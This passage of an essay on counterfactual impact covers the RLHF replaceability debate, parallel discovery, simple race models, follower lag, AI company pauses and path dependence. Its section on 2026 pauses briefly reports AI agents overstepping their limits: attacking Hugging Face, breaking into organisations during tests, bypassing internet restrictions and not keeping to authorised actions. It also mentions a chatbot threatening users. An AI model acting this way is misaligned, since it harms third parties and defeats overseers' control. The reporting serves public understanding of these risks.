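The equilibrium argument is a useful warning to funders, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much companies cut back when outsiders help. If a company cuts its spending by 50 cents for every outside dollar, half of the outside money still adds to the total. The argument also allows that companies may be slow to adjust, and outside work can fill the gap until they do. The value of filling it depends on how long it lasts. In the earlier deadline model, the method has a 15% chance of being needed each year, so the chance that it is needed during a two-month lead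 is only 2.7%.

### The dispute over RLHF

The most detailed public argument about replaceability in AI safety concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models to give answers that people like. Developers usually first train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

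Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would lead to safer and more ambitious methods. After ChatGPT's success, some people in AI safety thought this work had mainly made AI more profitable and started a race. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) replies that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' income at first, because imitation worked nearly as well. He adds that RLHF would matter more over time, but that it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would do it.

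One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF achieved nothing if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He wanted RLHF early so that researchers could start on the next problem, and in a cleaner and more flexible form than companies might otherwise have put together. So he was claiming a speed-up and perhaps a small redirection.

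He also admitted that the speed-up had been less useful than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up work, such as having AI systems debate each other to help people judge answers, didn't work well even on models as large as GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the ones that turned out to be needed. Because model size was the bottleneck, researchers could have done other things while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF.

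#### Ten billion dollars or a few weeks

The stored copies of the discussion leave out most of the commenters' names, but Christiano's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He doubted that anyone else would have done the same soon. GPT-3 had been available for well over a year before ChatGPT, and the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

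Christiano thought ChatGPT made such an impression because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. People would have found out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. So he preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

He also complained that if every important event in AI got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total. Another commenter replied that counterfactual impacts often add up to more than the total, as with two co-founders who each needed the other. That is right, but it also means nobody should add Habryka's $10 billion to similar estimates for GPT-3 or for decisions at Google.

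Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. Overall, he guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go to unusually ambitious research.

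These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of the release's effect. On Habryka's figures, its share would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would give it much less, because he thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka also worried about regulation, which he expected to become harder with Google and Microsoft both racing. That would be a redirection, which can't be measured in weeks.

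#### What the models showed

Both sides looked for evidence in two models that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, partly on the model's own most highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning and a reward model. If RLHF was crucial, text-davinci-003 should have been much better.

Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, thought the excitement came mostly from ChatGPT's free and convenient chat window. Matthew Barnett, another forecasting researcher, disagreed. He had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation and found it unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed better on the day it came out. Someone who used the models most days had noticed a big improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one after that.

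None of this evidence isolates the effect of RLHF. As the researcher Quintin Pope pointed out, OpenAI could also have improved text-davinci-003 in other ways. The earlier improvement in text-davinci-002 involved a new underlying model, so we can't attribute all of it to supervised fine-tuning.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing search chatbot that threatened and insulted some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that without RLHF, companies' chatbots would have behaved too badly to sell. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix the Bing chatbot.

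Another commenter thought Microsoft had done supervised fine-tuning badly. Bing's chatbot repeated itself a lot, and text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although their developers had trained them without RLHF. The chatbot could also search the web, which gave users new ways to provoke it. Bing shows that average quality is a poor guide to whether a company can safely sell a chatbot. But using it as evidence about RLHF requires guessing how Microsoft trained it.

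#### Who else was close, and what came later

Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams that Christiano's circle had not influenced.

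*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as a prominent use of RLHF. Sparrow is only weak evidence that people other than OpenAI's current and former staff were working on the method, because Geoffrey Irving, whose team at OpenAI had completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, had since moved to DeepMind.

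Later methods show that developers can replace most parts of RLHF. In 2023, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained a model, LIMA, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no human comparisons or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers introduced the same year, keeps the comparisons but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Anthropic had already replaced some of the human comparisons with an AI model's judgements.

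This supports Christiano's view that a useful chatbot didn't depend on RLHF in its original form, but it is weaker evidence about when one would have appeared. Direct preference optimisation builds on the mathematics of RLHF, so it might have come later without RLHF, and LIMA's developers already knew from ChatGPT that a good chatbot was possible. The case for a speed-up is therefore stronger than the case for any particular estimate of its length in weeks.

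## Parallel discovery and fast followers

In the argument over RLHF, everyone had to guess what other companies would have done. Sometimes a second group produces the same result without knowing about the first, which is called *parallel discovery*. The date when the second group finishes is better evidence than a guess, because it shows roughly when the result would have arrived anyway.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

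In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both thought of natural selection. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had collected 264 of these "multiples" by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) writes that they suggest a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He points out that this idea is itself a multiple, since people had come up with it repeatedly over the centuries.

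According to the historian Brooke, Merton also argued that multiples were the rule, and that singletons, or discoveries with only one discoverer, needed explaining rather than multiples. He regarded a singleton as a discovery that others would have made too if somebody had not got there first. He saw scientists' concern about priority as evidence for this, presumably because they would worry less about it if they had no rivals.

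If he was right, almost every discoverer's contribution is a speed-up. But a list of multiples can't show this without a count of all the singletons. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because nobody has a reason to invent something again once it is well known.

The people on the list may also not have discovered the same thing. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics harshly criticized Ogburn and Thomas for this imprecision. Their list has nine claimants to the telescope, with dates from 1558 to 1609. They also credit both Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace with the nebular hypothesis (that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas and dust), although Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail. Whether this was one discovery or two depends on how specifically we describe it, as with Toronto's and Zurich's tests, and a loose description makes redirections look like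 speed-ups.

The management researcher Michaël Bikard leaves that judgement to other scientists. His algorithm searches for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together, inside the same brackets. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that he found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Paired papers tend to have similar wording and to come out close together, often back to back in the same issue of a journal.

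Bikard compares the pairs to human twins. Because the idea is the same in both papers, differences in what happens to it afterwards can show the influence of its surroundings. His data are less useful for estimating how common parallel discovery is. A pair qualifies only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available, so the algorithm misses many parallel discoveries.

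#### What chance would produce

Even a very long list of multiples would not show that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose that luck alone decides how many people independently make each possible discovery during some period, and that the average is μ. The share of possible discoveries with exactly k discoverers then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events:

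P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

If μ = 1, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. So 42% of the discoveries people make are multiples, even though people miss more than a third of possible discoveries.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes a 1978 study in which he compared this distribution with Merton's list of multiples and with Ogburn and Thomas's. The distribution predicted almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had in both lists. He concluded that discoveries are so improbable that a large share of attempts fail completely, and that progress is therefore largely indeterminate. He also thought the lists might leave out many multiples, especially those with only a few discoverers.

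A year later, Simonton used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to test three explanations: chance, individual genius, and the zeitgeist, the idea that the conditions of the time make a discovery ready. Chance did best and the zeitgeist came second. His results are a good reason to doubt strong claims of inevitability, but they can't be used to measure how much science has missed, because nobody can count discoveries that were never made. That number has to come from the model.

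### How often somebody else is close

Surveys and publication records give a better idea of how common rivals are, because they include work that had no rivals. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, described in New Things Under the Sun, about 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, the chance of being beaten was about 2.5% per project.

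A study of evolutionary medicine covered 3,488 technical terms that were new to the field and stayed in use. In 5.6% of cases, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year, though some of those papers may have had the same author. The rate for US patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes about who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

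These figures cover rivals who were working at the same time, but counterfactual impact also depends on people who would have started later. If somebody abandons an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%.

The higher rate may be more realistic for important ideas. In structural biology, papers on proteins whose structures several teams had worked out averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. New Things Under the Sun concludes that an idea probably has backup discoverers if people can see in advance that it will matter. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only later are more likely to depend on a single discoverer, because few people are looking for them.

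This suggests that work on a safety problem that everybody already considers urgent will often produce a speed-up. A neglected problem offers a better chance of finding something nobody else would have, but most neglected problems probably don't turn out to matter. The 20-year figures also assume that the yearly chance of discovery stays constant. In practice, better tools may raise it, or researchers may lose interest in the question.

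The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the enemy side for long enough to show what each side did independently. Fabian Waldinger, who also studied the dismissals in Nazi Germany, examined this period with two colleagues. After the war began, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less and less alike until the war ended. If science always followed the same path, the two sides should have kept working on similar things.

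Something similar happened in the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When Soviet mathematicians became easier to reach, he learned that they had done a lot of work on similar problems. Both cases are evidence for redirection, because what people discovered depended on whose work they could read. But we can't tell from them how many of the most important results one side found and the other missed, and nobody seems to have counted.

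### Races to describe a protein

The best data on parallel discovery come from structural biology, where journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The bank keeps the structure secret until its release, usually two to six months after the upload. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched for cases in which a second team had uploaded the same structure before the first team's release. The second team had therefore finished without seeing the first team's result, so there is no need to guess whether it would have found the structure on its own.

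They found 1,611 of these races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The losing team had already uploaded its structure when the winner's became public, and normally released it within about six months, so the winner made the structure available a few months early at most.

The winners' rewards were out of proportion to this. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the pair's total, and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. A prestigious laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a prestigious one got only 46%. Citations are therefore a poor measure of how much difference the winner made.

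Losing a race to publish was still much less damaging than scientists believed. They also overestimated how likely it was. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a competitor would publish first after they had submitted a paper but before it was published. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. This weakens Merton's argument from scientists' concern about priority, because many scientists may be worrying about rivals who don't exist.

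Proteins are an unusually clear case of parallel discovery because there is one right answer, and two teams can easily tell whether they have found the same thing. Two teams' results can differ much more in most safety research.

### Discoveries with no known rival

Some discoveries seem to have been far ahead of everyone else's work. A popular example is Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. The closest earlier work was about 20 years old and lacked Shannon's central ideas.

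It is very hard to verify that the world would have waited decades for Shannon's theory without him. Once he had published, nobody had a reason to work it out again. Someone who was a year away from the same theorems would probably have turned to something else and left no trace in the literature.

Gregor Mendel's case is clearer. He presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists found them independently. Over those 35 years, biology developed almost as it would have without his experiments, so we know roughly how far ahead he was. But his work did little to speed up genetics, because biologists did not appreciate it until others had found the same laws.

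A long lead is therefore easiest to verify when it made little difference, because when people start using a discovery immediately, we can't see how long they would have taken to make it themselves. A result that had been missing for decades and that experts valued as soon as it appeared would be stronger evidence, but such cases are rare. Otherwise we have to rely on drafts, letters and what specialists say about their own progress, and even honest specialists may not know what a student in another country was about to finish.

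If a contribution is recent, the fact that nobody else has made it since is weak evidence that it came long before others would have. Stronger evidence is that several capable groups had tried for years with the same tools and made no progress.

### A simple race

A small model can show how the number of rivals affects a contribution's value. Suppose n groups work independently on the same problem, and each succeeds at a rate of λ a year, so that a group that hasn't yet succeeded has a λdt chance of doing so in any short period of length dt.

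With n groups, the combined rate is nλ, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nλ). Now suppose that the winning group vanishes just before it can tell anyone. The other n − 1 groups are still working, and in this model the time they have already spent doesn't change their chances. The expected further wait is

1/((n − 1)λ).

This is the winner's expected lead time. Adding one group to n others before the race starts is worth much less:

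1/(nλ) − 1/((n + 1)λ) = 1/(n(n + 1)λ).

Suppose there are five groups and λ = 0.25, so that each would take four years on average by itself. Losing the winner would delay the discovery by an average of one year. But with only four groups from the start, the expected wait for the first success would have been 1 year instead of 0.8, so having the fifth group saved only 0.2 years.

These results agree, because each of the five groups has a one-in-five chance of winning. The fifth group saves a year on average if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its expected saving is a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. A funder deciding beforehand whether to support a fifth group should expect to gain that much, although someone awarding a prize after the race may reasonably say that the winner brought the result forward by a year.

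| Groups in the race (λ = 0.25) | Expected wait for first success | Expected lead of the winner | Expected saving from the last group to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.33 years | 2 years | 0.67 years |
| 5 | 0.8 years | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 0.4 years | 0.44 years | 0.04 years |

The time saved by adding another group falls roughly with the square of the number of groups, so a tenth group saves only about 16 days. People who judge a field by its successes will overlook this, because they see the winner's lead and forget the grants to the groups that lost.

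Individual leads vary a lot around these averages. With five groups, the winner's lead averages one year but has a 10% chance of exceeding 2.3 years, so a crowded field can occasionally produce a large lead through luck.

#### When everyone is waiting for the same thing

Groups often can't make progress until they have something new, such as an AI model to study or cheaper computing power. Suppose five groups each succeed at a rate of 0.02 a year until a company releases the model they need, after which the rate rises to 1. On average, the first success then comes about ten weeks after the release, and the next comes three months later.

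At the rate before the release, four groups would have needed an average of 12.5 years to make the discovery. Estimating the winner's lead from those years without a discovery would greatly exaggerate it. Whoever released the model deserves most of the credit for the timing, provided that nobody else would have released a similar one soon.

*Timing Technology* describes how this happened with virtual reality. People foresaw it in the 1950s, and many tried to build it long before computers and screens were good enough. But a shared precondition doesn't guarantee rivals. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the headset company Oculus, said that somebody could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. There were hardly any groups working on it, even though the rate per group had risen.

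Groups can also share a mistake. If every losing group was using a method that could never have worked, the winner's lead was much longer than the formula gives, no matter how many groups were competing. The number of different approaches in a race therefore matters more than the number of groups.

The model also treats each group's speed as fixed, although competition changes how people work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that more promising proteins attracted more competition, and that teams finished those structures faster but at lower quality. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An extra competitor may therefore bring a safety method sooner but in a worse form, which could be a redirection if later researchers build on it.

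### Followers who have already seen the answer

A *fast follower* reproduces a result soon after seeing that it can be done. *Follower lag* is the time between the first result and its reproduction. Both dates are often public, so the lag is often easy to calculate. But it is an unreliable estimate of lead time, because the follower had help that it wouldn't have had on the baseline.

Albert Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert both arrived at the final equations of general relativity in late 1915, within days of each other. Hilbert was working from ideas Einstein had already published. Einstein had proposed the principle behind the theory in 1907, and by 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had published the idea that it would involve curved spacetime. The parallel discovery shows that someone else would soon have found the final equations without Einstein, but not how much later someone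 else would have had the earlier ideas.

Similarly, suppose a company reads Toronto's paper and builds its own disclosure test in six weeks. The company knew from the paper what to measure and that the measurement works. Without it, the company might have spent two years trying other things, or might never have thought of disclosure. Toronto's lead could therefore be many times longer than the six weeks it took to copy the test.

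Follower lag can also overestimate a team's lead. Zurich dropped its project when it saw Toronto's paper, so no second test appeared. Someone looking for followers would find none and might conclude that Toronto was years ahead, when its true lead was eight months.

Beaten teams in the protein data changed their plans in this way. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had started their experiments but hadn't uploaded a structure when a competitor published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from their first data to an upload than teams whose competitor published after they had uploaded. Many added further structures or wrote more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use the winner's structure to help work out their own. So the winner's publication made part of their work easier and gave them a reason to take on a larger project.

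Slow teams are more likely to have a competitor overtake them before they finish, which may explain some of the 1.4 years. The data also omit some teams, because people often abandon a project after a competitor finishes first.

Patents offer a rough idea of how much publication discourages people from repeating work. In 2000, the US patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until the patent was granted. New Things Under the Sun reports that 5 to 15% fewer applications then overlapped with pending ones. The effect is modest, perhaps because many inventors don't search the published applications or miss the relevant ones.

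A rival's drafts and unfinished software from before the announcement are better evidence of lead time than its later actions, which the announcement has influenced.

#### Lags between AI developers

Lags between AI companies can be very short. On 12 August 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 and claimed that it was as intelligent as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*). Anthropic had published its safety report on Fable 5 about nine weeks earlier, on 9 June. If the claim is right, SpaceXAI had probably been working on Grok 4.6 for some time before it saw Fable 5. The two models would then be closer to parallel discoveries, and nine weeks would be a reasonable guess at Anthropic's lead.

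The lag matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and developers can't take them back after release. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its new open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The best closed models had scored 53 on the firm's table earlier that month.

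To convert this gap from points into months, one has to find the first closed model that scored about 46 on the same version of the index and count from its release to Xiaomi's. That lag could still be misleading in the ways already described. Developers of open models can copy published methods and train on closed models' answers, so they might take much longer if the leading companies stopped publishing methods and releasing models. They can also train for well-known tests, which would make the measured lag shorter than the lag on real work.

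### When one developer holds back

Followers also limit what a developer can achieve by holding back. Suppose three companies are about to build the same dangerous system. The leader would finish today, the second company in two months and the third in five. If only the leader pauses for six months, the system is delayed by two months. If the second company also pauses for six months, the delay is five months. The delay reaches the full six months only if all three pause.

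In general, when the leading company pauses alone, it delays the system's first arrival by the length of its pause or by its lead over the next company, whichever is shorter. A company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay that arrival by pausing.

By pausing, the leader may gain more time than the usual follower lag suggests, because its competitors no longer have a finished system to learn from. This works only if the leader keeps quiet about what it has done. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by a model it hasn't released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Competitors can't use the model, but they can see from the papers what it is possible to build. A public pause might even shorten the delay if competitors speed up to take the lead.

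#### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

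In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

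Other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index, at 58. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 53 earlier in September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although it restricted access at first. OpenAI's restraint seems unlikely to have held back the most advanced AI systems by much, although the index measures general ability rather than danger.

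The pauses can still be useful. OpenAI's immediate problem was that its agents were getting past its controls. Stopping until it had better controls could prevent more of these incidents whether or not anyone else stopped. Follower lag limits the value of a pause only when the aim is to delay something that other companies will soon build too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

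The companies had a clear reason to start with evaluators, since one company can accept them alone and get most of the benefit, while slowing down alone might gain only a few weeks. Coordination has been harder to secure. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

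In February, Anthropic had already changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This makes some sense for a single company, since pausing with a two-week lead delays the technology by at most about two weeks. But if all the leading companies are close together and reason this way, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did.

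They could avoid this by promising to stop for as long as their competitors do. Each would then need to know that the others were keeping the promise, but training runs are easy to hide from competitors. Evaluators who already work inside the companies might be able to check, so Amodei's first proposal might also make his second more practical.

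## How a contribution changes direction

A company with a competitor two months behind can't delay a technology for long by itself, but it may still determine what form the technology takes if later developers have to build on its version. A redirection like this needs more than one possible outcome, a choice made while the outcome is still open, and something that keeps the choice in place afterwards.

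Toronto's test had all of these in the version of the story where Zurich would have scored answers to direct questions. If years of scores hadn't kept companies from switching, they might have dropped the test as soon as somebody published a better one, and Toronto's choice of what to measure would have mattered only until then.

### Pólya's urn

A simple model of path dependence is an urn that begins with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The mathematician George Pólya used it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. Here, red balls could stand for companies that use Toronto's test and black balls for companies that use Zurich's. Each new company would copy an existing one picked at random.

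Suppose the urn holds r red and b black balls. The chance of drawing red is r/(r + b), so the expected share of red after the next draw is

[r/(r + b)] × [(r + 1)/(r + b + 1)] + [b/(r + b)] × [r/(r + b + 1)] = r/(r + b).

The expected share of red after the next draw equals the current share. The same is true at every later draw, so the current share is also the expected final share. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. At the start, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the expected final share rises to 2/3.

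Now suppose that after 100 draws the urn holds 51 balls of each colour. Adding one red ball makes 52 of the 103 balls red, which raises the expected final share of red from 50% to about 50.5%. At the start, adding one red ball raised it by nearly 17 percentage points, or 34 times as much.

At the start, red's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Once the urn holds 51 balls of each colour, the split is still even, but there is about a 95% chance that red's final share will be between 40% and 60%.

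How much the first draw matters depends on how many balls we add after each draw. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives a result for any number of added balls, including fractions of a ball. We can use this result to calculate the effect of drawing red first.

| Balls added after each draw | Expected final share of red after a first red draw |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 92% |

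In Pólya's urn, both colours keep turning up however long the drawing goes on. For one colour to take over completely, its advantage has to grow faster than its numbers. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to a weight W(x), where x is the number of balls of that colour. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a proof that if the sum 1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + … is finite, only one colour is drawn after some point. With W(x) = x, as in Pólya's urn, the sum grows without limit. With W(x) = x², the sum is about 1.64, so one colour takes over, but nobody can know at the start which one.

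Path dependence is hard to identify in history. The draws from Pólya's urn have the same probabilities as if someone had picked red's final share at random beforehand and then drawn each ball independently, with that chance of red. So a historian who saw only the sequence of colours couldn't tell whether the early draws had caused the final share or merely revealed it. To find out, the historian would have to know how people chose, especially whether earlier adopters influenced later ones.

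### What holds a choice in place

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its dominance partly to accidents in the typewriter's early history. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, arrived at something close to QWERTY by rearranging his typewriter's keys until its metal typebars jammed less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but by the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

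Rival machines without typebars didn't need this arrangement. Some had a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's keyboard from the beginning. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn it. Economists call this *increasing returns*. Expectations could strengthen the effect, since people prefer to learn whatever they think will win.

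Trained typists also kept QWERTY in place because they were expensive to retrain. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

A technical standard can survive even when all its users would prefer another. Suppose five companies would each gain $3 million from a better safety test if they all adopted it, because they could compare scores. Switching costs $1 million, and a company that switches alone gains only $0.5 million, so each company does best to keep the old test while the others keep it. If they all switched, each would be $2 million better off. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes the same situation for new technologies in general. The companies could escape it by agreeing on a date to switch, so such a standard lasts only while something prevents an agreement.

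Laws can last without increasing returns. If a government requires companies to run Toronto's test, they have to run it until the government changes the rule, even if they could all agree on a better one. The same goes for a number in a law, such as the amount of computing power above which a training run needs approval. A legislature can make a law easier to revise by giving it an expiry date.

Shared concepts are harder to observe. If researchers come to think of honesty in AI as disclosing mistakes, they will collect data on disclosure, teach that definition to students and use it to judge grant applications. Someone with a different idea of honesty then has to persuade them it is worth studying before anyone will look at the results.

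### Keyboards and reactors

David thinks typewriter manufacturers settled on the wrong keyboard. He cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. The gain in efficiency supposedly paid for the retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. In three studies they cite, people typed 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster on Dvorak. If retraining took 100 hours, a typist who became 5% faster would need about 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time, which is a full year of work rather than ten days.

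If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, it is also odd that employers didn't pay for it. David's explanation is that typists could take the skill to another employer. That may be why employers in the 1940s didn't pay, but most people can now change their keyboard layout for free in a few seconds, and hardly anyone does. The gain may be too small to bother with, or relearning may be too unpleasant.

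David returned to the dispute in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), and Lewin reviewed both sides in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001). It is easy to confuse the question of whether another keyboard could have won with the question of whether it would have been better. Liebowitz and Margolis's comparison of typing speeds mainly concerns the second question. If the Ideal keyboard could have won and was about as good, QWERTY's victory was a redirection that hardly mattered. People who claim an important redirection have to show that the alternative was possible and that it would have been much better or worse.

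Nuclear power may be a more important case. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominate the market although people consider them inferior to other designs. He attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a civilian market appeared, light-water reactors had a large head start.

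The navy deliberately chose a reactor for its own purposes, and power companies with different needs ended up using it. Something similar could happen if a company designs a safety test to protect its brand and governments later adopt it to assess catastrophic risks.

Even so, it is hard to know how much better the other reactors would have been. Decades of use have revealed the light-water design's faults, but nobody built the other designs in large numbers, so we know less about their faults.

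### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The keyboard market and the nuclear industry are single cases, but hundreds of scientific fields have lost a leading figure. The earlier study showed that a star scientist's co-authors published less after the scientist died, but not whether other people filled the gap.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied entire fields instead. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to define the small fields in which each scientist had recently worked. They compared these 3,076 fields with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists hadn't died, leaving out the leading scientists' own papers in both groups.

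After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra papers fully made up for the missing ones. The increase was largest among highly cited papers, at about 38% for the top 1%.

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field before, rather than from the star's established rivals. They worked on the field's mainstream questions but brought different ideas. Their papers were more likely to draw only on work from outside the field and to use recent sources. Most of the growth was in papers that didn't cite the star. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers were overturning earlier results, so the change of direction seems to have been real but moderate.

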